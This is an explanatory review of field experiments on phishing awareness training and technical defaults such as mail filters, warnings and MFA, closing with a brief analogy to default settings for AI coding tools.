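# Security awareness training and technical defaults: what the evidence shows, and what it suggests for AI safety practice

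## Phishing, training and defaults: the basic concepts

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker sends a message that poses as legitimate, usually an email, to make the recipient give up a password, run malicious software or take some other harmful step. Attackers may send the same message to millions of people or write one for a single employee, which is called spear phishing. According to *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), campaigns that investigators attribute to the group Scattered Spider compromised 9,931 accounts in more than 130 organisations in 2022 and 2023.

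Organisations defend against phishing by teaching staff to recognise it and by changing their technology so that less depends on anyone recognising it. Most do both, but money and working hours are limited, so it matters which protects more. The answer may also matter for AI development, where tools have safer and less safe settings and employers face a similar choice between teaching developers and changing the tools.

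### One attack, stage by stage

Suppose an attacker puts up a copy of a company's login page. Posing as the IT team, the attacker then emails an office worker in the accounts department to say that her mailbox password expires today, and includes a link for renewing it. This story and its wording are the *lure*.

For the attack to work, the email has to reach her inbox, she has to open it, and she has to click the link. She then has to type her password into the fake page, which sends it straight to the attacker. Finally, the attacker has to use it on the real login page, perhaps to read her mail or send out invoices in her name. *Phishing Guidance* (2023), a joint guide by the American security organisations CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC, also covers attacks meant to put a program on the victim's computer. These begin in the same way, but at the fourth stage, instead of typing in her password,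 she runs a file, for instance by opening an attached document and allowing the macro (a small program) inside it to start.

| Stage | What happens | Defences that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The email reaches her inbox | Checks on whether the sender's address is genuine; mail filters |
| Opening | She reads it | A warning on the email; a button for reporting it; what she remembers from training |
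| Click | Her browser requests the fake page | Blocking of known malicious sites by the browser or the company network; training |
| Password or file | She types in her password or runs the attachment | A password manager that fills in nothing on a fake site; blocked macros; up-to-date software; training |
| Use of the access | The attacker logs in as her or controls her computer | A second login step; accounts with few privileges; monitoring and a quick response |

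Training can help at any of the three middle stages, because the recipient may notice something odd about the email, the link or the page. It cannot stop the email from arriving. Once the attacker has her password, training helps only if she realises what has happened and tells someone.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts much the same defences into four layers in its guidance *Phishing attacks*, and illustrates them with a real case. A financial company with about 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails that were disguised as urgent invoices and carried malicious software called Dridex. The mail filter stopped 1,750 of them. Staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that arrived. In 13 of those cases the software failed to start because the device was up to date. In the other case it installed itself, but the company detected and blocked its attempt to contact its operator, and the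 clean-up took a few hours. The case shows that a click does not always lead to a break-in, but the NCSC picked it to show the layers working, and one case cannot establish how much each layer contributes in general.

### Two kinds of training

*Annual awareness training* is a yearly security course, usually online and compulsory, that covers phishing among other threats. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a hospital system where the course consists of videos and interactive quizzes. The personnel system there assigns the course again 365 days after an employee last completed it. Regulators and insurers often require such training.

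*Embedded training* starts with a *simulated phishing* message, a harmless imitation that the organisation sends to its own staff. An employee who clicks on the link sees a page explaining that they have failed an exercise and what they should have noticed. The idea is that people learn best right after a mistake, during their ordinary work. Anyone who ignores the message gets no lesson that time.

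Courses and embedded training therefore reach people at different moments. *SoK* (Franz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on helping users resist phishing, sorts measures by whether they act before, during or after the user's decision. A course comes before the decision, possibly by many months, and embedded training comes after it. Neither happens while users are looking at the link, so users have to remember what they learned and apply it to a lure they have not seen before.

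### Five technical measures

People who argue for "technical measures" can mean quite different things. The example of the office worker and the fake login page shows how five of them differ.

A *filter* on the mail server identifies the email about the expiring password as phishing and removes it, so she never has to judge it. The NCSC distinguishes blocking, where the email never arrives, from filtering in a narrower sense, where it goes to a junk folder and she can still find it and click. A stricter filter also removes more genuine mail, so somebody has to decide how strict it should be.

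A *warning* leaves the choice to the user. A banner may label an email as suspicious, or a browser may show a notice before a fake page, with a link to continue anyway. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, explain that mail systems use warnings as well as filters because they sometimes detect something risky but aren't sure enough to classify the email as phishing. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, an early analysis of how people fail in security tasks, reports that specialists in warnings recommend them only as a last resort, when designers cannot feasibly remove the hazard.

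A *default* is a setting that applies when the user does nothing, and that the user can change. Suppose her employer turns on *multi-factor authentication* (MFA) for every account, so that logging in takes something besides the password, such as a code from her phone. She types her password into the fake page. The attacker tries it on the genuine page but cannot log in without the code. A colleague who found the codes annoying and turned them off does not have this protection. If the employer had only offered MFA, only the people who turned it on would have it. A measure's *take-up* is the share of the people it reaches who use or complete it.

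A *requirement* is a setting that she cannot decline if she wants to keep using the service. The technology may be the same, but the employer has removed the option to turn it off, so her colleague now enters codes too.

Codes have a weakness, whether they are a default or a requirement. CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC describe how the fake page can also ask for the six-digit code, which the attacker then enters with the password on the genuine site. A *redesign* removes the unsafe option. Here, the employer replaces passwords and codes with *phishing-resistant authentication*, such as a security key whose proof works only on the genuine site. Even if the email and page fool her completely, she has nothing useful to type in. The unsafe option remains, however, if the employer keeps the old password login as a fallback.

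These five terms can overlap, because "filter", "warning" and "redesign" describe what happens to the attack, while "default" and "requirement" describe who controls the setting. The NCSC, for example, tells organisations to make sure mail filtering is on by default for all users, which makes it both a filter and a default. Blocked macros are a default if the office worker can unblock them and a requirement if only the IT department can. So when someone claims that "defaults work", the benefit may come from the technology, the high take-up, or both.

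### How to measure an effect

Research on training usually measures the *failure rate*, the share of recipients who take the unsafe step that a study counts. Ho and colleagues count clicks on the link, while Lain and colleagues count both clicks and "dangerous actions" such as submitting a password or enabling macros. A click is weaker evidence of harm than a dangerous action, since a person may click, look at the page and close it.

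The *reporting rate* is the share of recipients who report the message as suspicious. It is separate from the failure rate because many people neither click nor report, and some click first and report afterwards, as in the Dridex case. The NCSC advises organisations to count reports as well as clicks. It argues that people have a reason to keep quiet if their organisation appears to value an absence of problems.

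Both rates leave out emails that the filter would have stopped. To run a simulation, the security team has to set the mail system to let the messages through, as it did in the hospital system that Ho and colleagues studied. The click rate depends heavily on which emails are counted. In the Dridex case, staff clicked on 28% of the emails that arrived, but less than 1% of those the attackers sent.

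To find out what training does, researchers also need a *control group* of people who are not trained. If researchers only test the same staff before and after training, fewer may fail the second test because its lure was less convincing.

Suppose that 10% of the control group fail and 8.3% of the trained group do. The difference is 1.7 *percentage points*. The *relative change* is a fall of 17%, because 1.7 is 17% of 10. Both figures are correct, but "17% fewer failures" sounds much larger, and a company selling training will presumably quote it. Some papers make the two measures easy to confuse. Ho and colleagues, for example, write differences in percentage points with a plain per cent sign.

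Many studies report an *odds ratio* instead. The odds of failing are the number of people who fail divided by the number who do not. These odds are 10/90, or 0.111, in the control group and 8.3/91.7, or 0.0905, in the trained group. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or 0.81. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means lower odds of failing in the trained group. Researchers use odds ratios because the standard statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them, and those models can adjust for other influences, such as the lure or how often a person has failed before. When failures are rare, an odds ratio gives a close estimate of the relative fall in the failure rate. Here, 0.81 suggests a fall of 19%, and the true figure is 17%. The estimate is less accurate when failures are common. A fall from 50% to 41.5% is also a relative fall of 17%, but its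 odds ratio is 0.71, which could be misread as a fall of 29%.

Chance affects all of these numbers. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and each time calculated a range called a *95% confidence interval*, 95% of those ranges would contain the true value. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval for the odds ratio in the example runs from about 0.60 to 1.11. It includes 1, so researchers cannot rule out that the training had no effect. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.90. It excludes 1, so researchers would call the result statistically significant. The training is equally effective in both experiments, but the larger one measures its effect more precisely. A very large study can therefore find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter in practice.

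Whether a reduction in the failure rate is too small to matter depends partly on the attack. Suppose the attacker needs only one victim and, somewhat unrealistically, that recipients fail independently of each other. If the attacker writes to five people, the fall from 10% to 8.3% cuts the chance of at least one failure from 41% to 35%. If the attacker writes to fifty, the chance falls only from 99.5% to 98.7%, which is hardly worth having.

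### Three premises

The case for moving effort from teaching to technology, and for applying the same lesson to AI, rests on three premises:

1. Training, as organisations usually deliver it, changes behaviour only a little or only for a short time.
2. Technical measures protect more than training does.
3. The same holds for developers who build AI systems: whether they work safely depends more on what their tools do by default than on what anyone has taught them.

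The second premise does not follow from the first. Training and the alternatives could both be weak, or the alternatives could be so burdensome and irritating that people find ways around them. Ho and colleagues think it likely that an organisation with finite resources would gain more from technical countermeasures, and name hardware-based MFA and password managers. But "technical measures" covers all five of the things above, and the premise could be true of a redesign but false of a warning that everybody clicks through. Training and filters are also hard to compare because training is measured by how many people fail, and filters by how many messages they stop. Research does not always include both. Franz and colleagues, for example, left invisible filters out of their survey because users cannot act on them.

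A more basic objection is that some judgements need a person. Cranor wanted designers to keep people out of security decisions wherever possible, but accepted that an employee may know better than any program whether a particular attachment is suspicious in its context. The NCSC criticises heavy reliance on training but keeps user education as one part of its layered approach.

The third premise is an argument by analogy and is the most open to doubt. A developer might let an AI coding assistant run commands on her computer. A course could teach her to confine the assistant to one folder first, or the assistant could come confined until she changes the setting. Like the office worker, she is probably not thinking mainly about safety, which favours the default. But there may be nobody deceiving her, she may have plenty of time to think, and she may have a good reason for wanting wider access.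 Cranor recommended well-chosen defaults for users who are unlikely to have relevant insight into the options, and a developer may well have that insight. However, Cranor also warned that experts are more likely to second-guess a security warning and wrongly conclude that the risk is small.

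## Field experiments on phishing training

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran early experiments on embedded training between 2007 and 2009. People who had seen the lesson clicked on phishing links far less often than people who had not. When other researchers tried similar lessons on thousands of employees at work, most of the benefit disappeared. In one company, staff who got the lesson clicked more than staff who did not.

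### The PhishGuru studies

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, developed PhishGuru, a training system that sent people simulated phishing emails and showed anyone who clicked a short comic strip about avoiding fraud. The first tests took place in a laboratory. In one, described in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, three groups of 14 volunteers acted out a role and worked through a mix of phishing, spam and genuine email. According to a summary by the university's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory, people who got embedded training made better decisions than people who only received security notices, and still remembered the lesson a week later.

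Volunteers in a laboratory know they are being watched and have set time aside. Ho and colleagues note that participants in one laboratory study of phishing training spent 15 minutes on the material. Employees with other work to do are unlikely to spend that long. Kumaraguru and Sheng therefore tested PhishGuru with staff at a Portuguese company in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (2008). Staff did better two days after the lesson than before it, and their results did not change significantly between day two and day seven.

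All the participants in that study worked on one floor of an office building, and Kumaraguru later acknowledged significant contamination between the groups, presumably because people who were not supposed to see the lesson heard about it from colleagues. Ho and colleagues add that the study had no true control group, so the later emails may simply have been less convincing than the first.

Kumaraguru's doctoral thesis, *PhishGuru* (2009), reported a more careful experiment, which he and his colleagues also published as *School of Phish*. The participants were 515 members of his university, mostly students and staff, in 26 departments and many buildings. One group got no lesson. Members of a second group saw the comic strip if they clicked on a simulated phishing email sent on day 0. A third group received one such email on day 0 and another on day 14. All three groups kept receiving test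 emails until day 28.

About half of the participants clicked on day 0, and Kumaraguru based his main comparison on them. Four weeks later, 54.4% of the 90 clickers in the control group clicked on another phishing email, compared with 27.0% of the 89 who had seen the lesson once and 32.5% of the 77 in the group with two chances to see it. The comparison is sensible because the controls had made the same mistake on the same day and differed only in what they saw next. However, it covers only people who got a lesson, not everyone in the group. If the lesson did nothing for the half who never saw it, a gain of 27 points among clickers comes to about 14 points over the whole group, which would still be far more than anyone has found since.

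Kumaraguru measured the second lesson's effect among people who had clicked on both day 0 and day 14. On day 28, 31.4% of those with one lesson gave information to the fake website, compared with 14.7% of those with two. The two groups no longer differed significantly in how many clicked, so anyone counting only clicks would have concluded that the second lesson had worn off.

Kumaraguru also sent genuine emails to check whether the training had made people afraid of every link, which would reduce clicks on phishing without teaching anyone to recognise it. On day 28, 38.9% of those in the control group who had clicked on day 0 clicked on the genuine email, compared with 32.3% and 35.1% in the trained groups. The differences were not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so the study could have missed a modest loss of trust.

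A company may not see the same results. Participants aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to click, both before and after training, and a university has many people of that age. Participants may also have been new to the subject. One wrote in the follow-up survey that this should be among the first things incoming students learn, which suggests that this participant had not been taking the course every year.

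### Staff who do not read the lesson and staff who keep clicking

Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, tested the idea again with 1,359 employees. They sent three rounds of carefully written spear phishing emails and wrote four versions of the lesson, each framed differently. They found that the framing had no significant effect on later clicks. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the trial, failure rates also did not differ significantly between the trained staff and the control group. Many people clicked on every link or on none, whether or not they had received training.

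Many of the employees had not read the lesson. According to Vanderbilt University, where one of the researchers was a dean, employees closed the training page and told the help desk they suspected it was part of the attack. Their caution was reasonable, since they had just clicked on a suspicious link and an unrequested page had opened. If people closed the page unread, the trial mainly tested this way of delivering lessons, and it provides little evidence about whether the lesson works on someone who reads it.

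An employer could avoid this problem by requiring the training for the people who seem to need it most. Ho and colleagues describe an American health system that did this, which Gordon and colleagues studied in *Evaluation of a Mandatory Phishing Training Program for High-Risk Employees at a US Healthcare System* (2019). The health system required employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years to take an intensive course. In the next five simulations, this group still failed more often than other employees.

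This comparison is a poor test of the course. People who have failed five times start out far worse than their colleagues, so they could have improved a great deal and still have been worse afterwards. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would have needed a group of equally frequent clickers who did not take it. The study does show that people who took the course still clicked more often than their colleagues, so an organisation that relies on such a course will still have some employees who are unusually likely to click.

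### A lesson and a warning, tested on the same staff

The experiment by Lain and colleagues is the most useful for comparing training with technology, because they tested both on the same people. Their partner, a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services, chose 14,733 of them at random and sent each one eight simulated phishing emails between July 2019 and October 2020. Five emails linked to a fake website and three had an attachment. The lures were the kind criminals send to a whole company, such as a parcel notice or a request to move to a new mail system.

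Chance determined three things about each participant:

- whether the phishing emails carried no warning, a short warning that the message looked suspicious, or a detailed warning that listed the reasons;
- whether a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling macros, led to a training page or to no training;
- whether the company always told them if an email they had reported was malicious, or only told them when they had reported a harmless one.

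These settings combine into twelve groups of 1,223 to 1,231 people each. Six groups had the training page and six did not, and each of the three warning settings covered four groups. The two sides of every comparison therefore differ in size by less than 1%, so their click counts can be compared directly.

| Setting | People, approximately | Clicks | Clicks as a share of emails | Dangerous actions |
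|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training page | 7,370 | 3,087 | 5.2% | 2,155 |
| Training page | 7,370 | 3,593 | 6.1% | 2,730 |
| No warning | 4,910 | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 |
| Short warning | 4,910 | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 |
| Detailed warning | 4,910 | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 |

Every participant appears in the table twice, once under training and once under warnings. Staff in the training groups clicked 16% more often and took 27% more dangerous actions. Compared with staff who saw no warning, those who saw a short warning clicked 64% less often, and those who saw a detailed one clicked 67% less often. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant, so listing the reasons in the detailed warning seems to have added little.

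In this study, the lesson failed and the warning succeeded with the same workforce, in the same year and against the same eight emails. Researchers who compare training in one organisation with warnings in another cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the staff, the lures or the year.

However, the warning had an advantage over the training page because it appeared on every simulated phishing email, while people were deciding what to do. The training page appeared only after someone had taken a dangerous action, which only about a quarter of participants ever did. The warning also never appeared on genuine emails. Real mail software misses some attacks and flags some harmless messages, and people who often see false alarms may stop paying attention. Lain and colleagues also point out that staff could have learned to associate the warning with exercises. The two-thirds reduction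 is therefore probably close to the best a warning could do.

The reason training made things worse is less clear. The training page told employees that they had failed an exercise, showed them what they had missed, and offered tips, a video and quizzes. A specialist company helped design it according to accepted good practice. Of the participants who clicked on two or more phishing emails, 801 were in the training groups and 647 were not. Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and got 151 complete answers. Of those who remembered the page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. The explanation remains a guess, because the answers were few and came from people who chose to reply. Reading the page was also voluntary, and Lain and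 colleagues do not claim that compulsory training would fail in the same way.

### How quickly staff report

The company had also given its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Participants used it on 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, or about 9%. Most participants never used it, but 4,260 reported at least one email.

An organisation doesn't need everybody to report, though, if the first few reports come quickly. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and between 30% and 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker wrote to 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. This is an extrapolation, because the company sent its simulations at random times and not all at once. The estimate is promising given the timing of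 clicks at Carnegie Mellon, where half of the people who eventually clicked did so within two hours, and 90% within eight. A security team that acted on the first reports could remove the email from other inboxes before many of the clicks.

Employees' reports were accurate 68% of the time, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as accurate. More than 21,000 employees had the reporting button. An automatic system checked their reports first and left about one and a half emails a day for a person to examine. During the last five months, the reports also helped the company find 252 real phishing campaigns, which had sent it 28,830 emails. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months.

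Lain and colleagues conclude that praising people for correct reports encourages them to report more, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on warnings. They compared people who had received this praise with people who had not. The second group included some who would have been praised for a correct report but had only ever reported harmless emails, so the groups differed in how well they spotted phishing as well as in the feedback they got.

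### A small gain in a hospital system

Ho and colleagues ran their experiment at UC San Diego Health between January and October 2023. The hospital system sent a simulated phishing email in each of eight months, and the final data cover 19,789 full-time employees. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups of about 3,950 people. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw a "404" error, as if the page did not exist. Employees in the other groups who clicked saw one of four lessons.

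Two of the lessons were static pages, and the other two were interactive and took employees through questions about an example. In each pair, one lesson gave general advice and the other pointed out the warning signs in the email that the employee had clicked on. Ho and colleagues could therefore test two popular ideas, that people learn more by doing and that they learn more from their own mistakes.

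The four trained groups together had 9.5% lower odds of failing than the control group (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). Averaged across the ten lures, the failure rate was 13.76% in the control group and 12.04% in the trained groups, which is the 1.7 percentage point difference that Ho and colleagues report. That is a relative fall of 12.5%, a little more than the odds ratio implies. The two figures can differ because the average counts every lure equally, whereas the statistical model adjusts for the lure, the month and earlier failures, and excludes the first month, when nobody had yet had a lesson.

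The gain is small, though unlikely to be due to chance. For the groups as a whole, it hardly depended on whether the training was a static page or an exercise, or on whether it was general or about the employee's own email. Averaged over the lures in the same way, failure rates were 12.2% with the general static page, 12.0% with the static page about the employee's own email, 11.9% with the general exercise and 12.1% with the exercise about the employee's own email.

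The remaining failures were spread across many employees, not confined to a few careless people whom the hospital could have singled out. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a phishing email. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, though only 9.8% had done so three times or more. Hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. This is a problem for embedded training, which is given only to people who have just failed, on the assumption that the others don't need it.

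### Who finishes the lesson

The hospital's software also recorded how long people kept the training page open. Depending on the format, employees closed it immediately in 37% to 51% of visits, though some of these may be visits where the browser blocked the timing script. More than half of all visits ended within ten seconds. Employees clicked the button confirming that they had finished in only 24% of visits. The figure was 32.6% for the general static page and 15.6% for the general exercise, which required them to answer every question before they could reach the button.

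People completed 23% of the first lessons they saw and 24% of the later ones, so they do not seem to have grown tired of the lessons. Ho and colleagues think the completion rates are more likely low because people are at their computers to do things other than security.

Among employees given interactive lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had completed none (odds ratio 0.809, interval 0.730 to 0.896). Among employees given static lessons, completing one made no significant difference, but each further lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing (odds ratio 1.185, interval 1.110 to 1.266).

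Employees were randomly assigned a format but chose whether to finish it, so the first figure is not clear evidence that good training works when people finish it. People who answer every question in a security exercise may be more careful in general, and would perhaps have clicked less without it. Ho and colleagues reply that people who finish the static page should then also click less, and they don't. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't rule out the explanation, because different kinds of people may have finished each format. Scrolling to the bottom of a page takes less effort than answering questions, and about twice as many people finished the general static page as finished the general exercise.

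The bad result for static lessons has a similar problem, because only people who keep failing can complete several lessons. The model adjusts for how often each person had failed before, but that may not cover everything that makes someone prone to click. The static-lesson groups as a whole still did better than the control group. To find out whether completion helps, an organisation would have to randomly assign some people to a lesson they could not close, then compare everyone in that group with everyone in the other group.

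### Courses taken before the attack

People who want credit for a compulsory course cannot close it after ten seconds. Everyone at UC San Diego Health had to take the annual course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues instead compared employees who had taken it at different times. If the course helps and people gradually forget it, those who took it last month should do better than those who took it last year.

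Employees who had last taken the course more than a year earlier did about as well as those who had just finished it. For each additional 30 days since the course, the odds ratio for failing was 0.998 (interval 0.996 to 1.000), which is almost no change and, if anything, a slight decrease in failures.

This argument depends on people forgetting their training, because a course whose effect lasted for years would give the same flat line. A permanent effect on behaviour seems unlikely, though. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, scores on security quizzes rose after training but returned to their starting level within four or five months. In another study they cite, by Back and Guerette, employees of an American university who had completed awareness training were more likely to click than those who had not, but the researchers had not truly randomised the groups.

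Rozema and Davis tested a course more directly, at an American financial technology firm between December 2024 and April 2025. One group of 6,023 employees watched lecture videos and took a quiz. Another 6,026 did the same and then practised on about 20 example emails. A control group of 462 got no security training until after the study. Each of the 12,511 employees then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

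| Group | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lecture | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lecture and exercises | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Rozema and Davis conclude that the training was ineffective, and they state in their paper's title that such training "(still) does not work".

The result is less certain than one would expect from a trial of 12,511 people, because only 462 were in the control group. The firm had to train most of its staff for legal reasons. About 45 of the controls clicked, and a handful more or fewer would have changed their rate noticeably. A rough 95% interval for the effect of training runs from a fall of 2.1 percentage points in the click rate to a rise of 3.5. That range includes the 1.7-point fall found at UC San Diego Health. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it provides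 very little evidence on whether there is a small one.

A more hopeful result has the same weakness. Training seemed to increase clicks on easy lures and reduce them on hard ones, with falls of 9 to 10 points in the model's terms for hard lures. The p-value for this pattern in clicks was 0.014, which Rozema and Davis call non-significant even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result depends on perhaps 170 people in the control group who received a hard lure, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

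An earlier poster by Rozema and Davis (2025), *Does Phishing Training Work?*, reported that training had an impact in a trial of about 4,000 employees at an American financial technology firm. Interactive training had reportedly raised reporting of the phishing email by 37% compared with the control group. The gain was much smaller in the full paper, where 9.9% of employees given the exercises reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the control group. That is a relative gain of 11%, which could easily be due to chance.

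### Differences between lures

In these trials, the choice of lure mattered more than any of the lessons. At UC San Diego Health, an email about a suspended Outlook account fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. The theme alone does not explain the gap, since an email about enrolling for staff benefits fooled only 7.6%.

| Lure | Control group | Four trained groups, lowest to highest |
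|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Login to account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Docusign document | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Training helped most, in relative terms, on the warning about an account login, which few people fell for anyway. It made almost no difference on the vacation policy lure, which fooled the most people. Attackers who can choose their lure will presumably choose one like the vacation policy.

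Such differences also make it easy for an organisation to misread its own figures. If a security team sent the vacation email in January, ran a course in March and sent the Outlook email in June, its failure rate would fall from about 31% to 2% even if the course had no effect, and the team might well credit the course.

The American standards agency NIST has proposed the NIST Phish Scale for rating in advance how hard a phishing email is to detect. As Rozema and Davis explain it, raters look for *cues* that might give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious web address. They also judge its *premise alignment*, which is how closely the story fits what recipients normally deal with at work. An email is harder to detect when it has few cues and its story concerns an everyday task.

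At the financial technology firm, two members of the security staff independently rated the difficulty of 19 emails, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The scale therefore predicted which emails would fool more people, but not who would click, since difficulty accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in clicking between individuals. Rozema and Davis conclude that a firm can reach a target of, say, 2% clicks by sending easy lures, without making anyone safer. They also doubt that the scale will stay useful as criminals use AI to write messages without the traditional mistakes.

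### What the control groups received

The three large trials differ on whether training hurts, does nothing or helps a little, but none found a large benefit. Lain and colleagues measured a rise in clicks of just under one percentage point, Ho and colleagues measured a fall of 1.7 points, and Rozema and Davis's data are hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than 2 points. Trained staff at none of these workplaces came close to the improvement at Carnegie Mellon.

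Chance does not easily explain why training did harm in one company but brought a small gain in the hospital system, since both results were statistically significant. Ho and colleagues suggest that the style of the lesson matters, because Lain and colleagues used a page much like Ho's static ones. But Ho's static groups also did slightly better than the controls, so style can be only part of the answer. The trials also differed in what triggered the lesson. In the hospital system a click was enough, whereas in the company it took a dangerous action. In a later and smaller trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and others found a small benefit, as Ho and colleagues report, so harm is not the usual result.

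The word "control" also covers rather different experiences:

| Trial | What the trained groups got | What the comparison group got |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaraguru, Carnegie Mellon | A comic strip after a click, once or twice | The same test emails and no comic strip |
| Lain and colleagues | A voluntary training page after a dangerous action | The same emails and no training page, in a company that had already been running simulations with training |
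| Ho and colleagues | One of four lessons after each click | An error page after each click, and the same compulsory annual course as everyone else |
| Rozema and Davis | A compulsory course shortly before one test email | The same test email, with the course postponed until after the study |

The control groups in the three large trials already knew something about phishing. Employees at all three organisations knew that their employer might send them simulated attacks. At the financial technology firm, which required regular training, many of the controls had probably taken the course in earlier years. Even the error page at UC San Diego Health may have taught something, as Ho and colleagues admit, because a person who clicks on a link about vacation days and gets an error may begin to wonder about the email.

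The trials therefore measure what one more lesson adds for staff who have already had some. An employer deciding whether to buy another course or another year of simulations faces much the same question, so the trials are the right evidence for that decision. They don't show what would happen if an employer abolished security training altogether, because none of them included a group that had gone several years without any.

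## Why training effects are small, and the case for keeping it

In the large workplace trials, one more lesson cut the failure rate by a couple of percentage points at best. The right remedy depends on why the effect was so small. Staff who know the signs of phishing but aren't looking for them need reminding, and staff who have forgotten the signs need teaching again. If the lessons mostly reach people who will click regardless of training, the employer has to protect them another way. And if following the advice takes more effort than it is worth, the advice needs to change.

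### Knowing the signs and not looking for them

Embedded training teaches people, reminds them that phishing exists, and may make them worry about what happens if they fail again. *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a trial published by Lain and others in 2024, tried to separate these effects. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland between August and October 2021. Each email linked to a page that asked for login details, and the researchers counted a failure only when someone submitted something.

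The researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of nine groups. After a failure, employees in three groups saw a training page immediately, those in three others got an email the next morning directing them to the same page, and the rest got no training. Within each set of three, one group also faced a threat, one was promised a reward for reporting phishing, and one had neither. The threat was an email sent the morning after a failure and copied to the employee's manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Employees who failed again got a second email requiring them to take the training.

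The table covers people who failed at least once, since nobody else received a lesson or a threat. The percentages combine the shares the researchers report for two and for three emails.

| What followed a failure | People | Failed again | Clicked on two or three emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.9% | 45.7% |
| Training page the next morning | 146 | 13.7% | 37.0% |
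| Threat | 136 | 15.4% | 33.1% |
| Training page at once, and threat | 143 | 14.0% | 37.1% |

All four treated groups failed again significantly less often than the controls. People who got only the threat did at least as well as people who got only the immediate training page, and clicked significantly less. Adding the page to the threat made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that embedded training helps because it reminds people, and that its content contributes little or nothing.

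The first half of that conclusion goes further than the study's design allows. The threat was much more than a reminder, because it involved the employee's manager and a penalty. Supervisors enforced a seven-day deadline for the next-morning lesson, so it also came with some pressure. Nobody told the controls that they had failed. To isolate the effect of a reminder, the company would have needed a group that got only the plain message "this was a test and you failed it". The researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder on its own.

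The numbers are also small. The immediate lesson's advantage comes largely from the people who failed all three tests, ten in the control group and one in the lesson group. More people in the lesson group had failed in the first place, which must be chance because the lesson came afterwards. Across everyone and all three emails, the failure rate was 12.3% with the immediate lesson and 11.6% without it.

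Interviews with 25 participants give the attention explanation more support. Twenty of them had failed at least two of the three tests, and almost none had gone through the training page. Some had no time, and others closed the page as soon as they realised the email was a test. One participant who did read it could list its "golden rules" and already knew them all, but had still failed. Participants blamed the volume of email and their habit of working through it quickly. The company had invited about 200 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

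A few interviewees mistook the training page for a security feature that had just protected them from a real attack. Lain and colleagues had suspected this kind of false confidence in their earlier trial, where staff who got the lesson clicked more.

If a lesson works mainly as a reminder, its effect should depend on how recent it is, and the trials roughly fit that pattern. Kumaraguru tested people within four weeks of the comic strip, and clicks fell by half. In the 2024 trial, which sent three emails over six weeks, repeat failures fell clearly. The hospital system sent an email in each of eight months and found a small gain. The earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, with eight emails over 15 months, showed no gain. These workplaces differed in many other ways, though, and only a trial that varied the interval at random could show whether recency explains the results.

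### Knowledge that fades

People also forget what they learn. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) tested 409 employees of a German state surveying office. The office gave all its staff a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security, held in person for groups of up to forty. Before and after the tutorial, staff judged whether emails shown in screenshots were phishing or genuine.

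Their judgements were significantly better straight after the tutorial and four months later, but after six months the difference from their original level was no longer significant. In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues still found a significant improvement after five months. A difference that stops being significant has not necessarily disappeared, so six months is a sensible time for a reminder, but the result doesn't show that people have forgotten everything by then.

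Reinheimer and colleagues then tried four reminders: a text, a shorter text, a video and a set of interactive examples. Twelve months after the tutorial, staff who had received the video or the interactive examples still did significantly better than they had before it. The office decided to send both to everyone every six months.

Other studies of forgetting disagree with one another. Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, describe one in which schoolchildren lost the benefit of training within four weeks. In another, training had no effect after ten days but had one after 63 days, which is hard to explain except by chance or a difference in the test emails.

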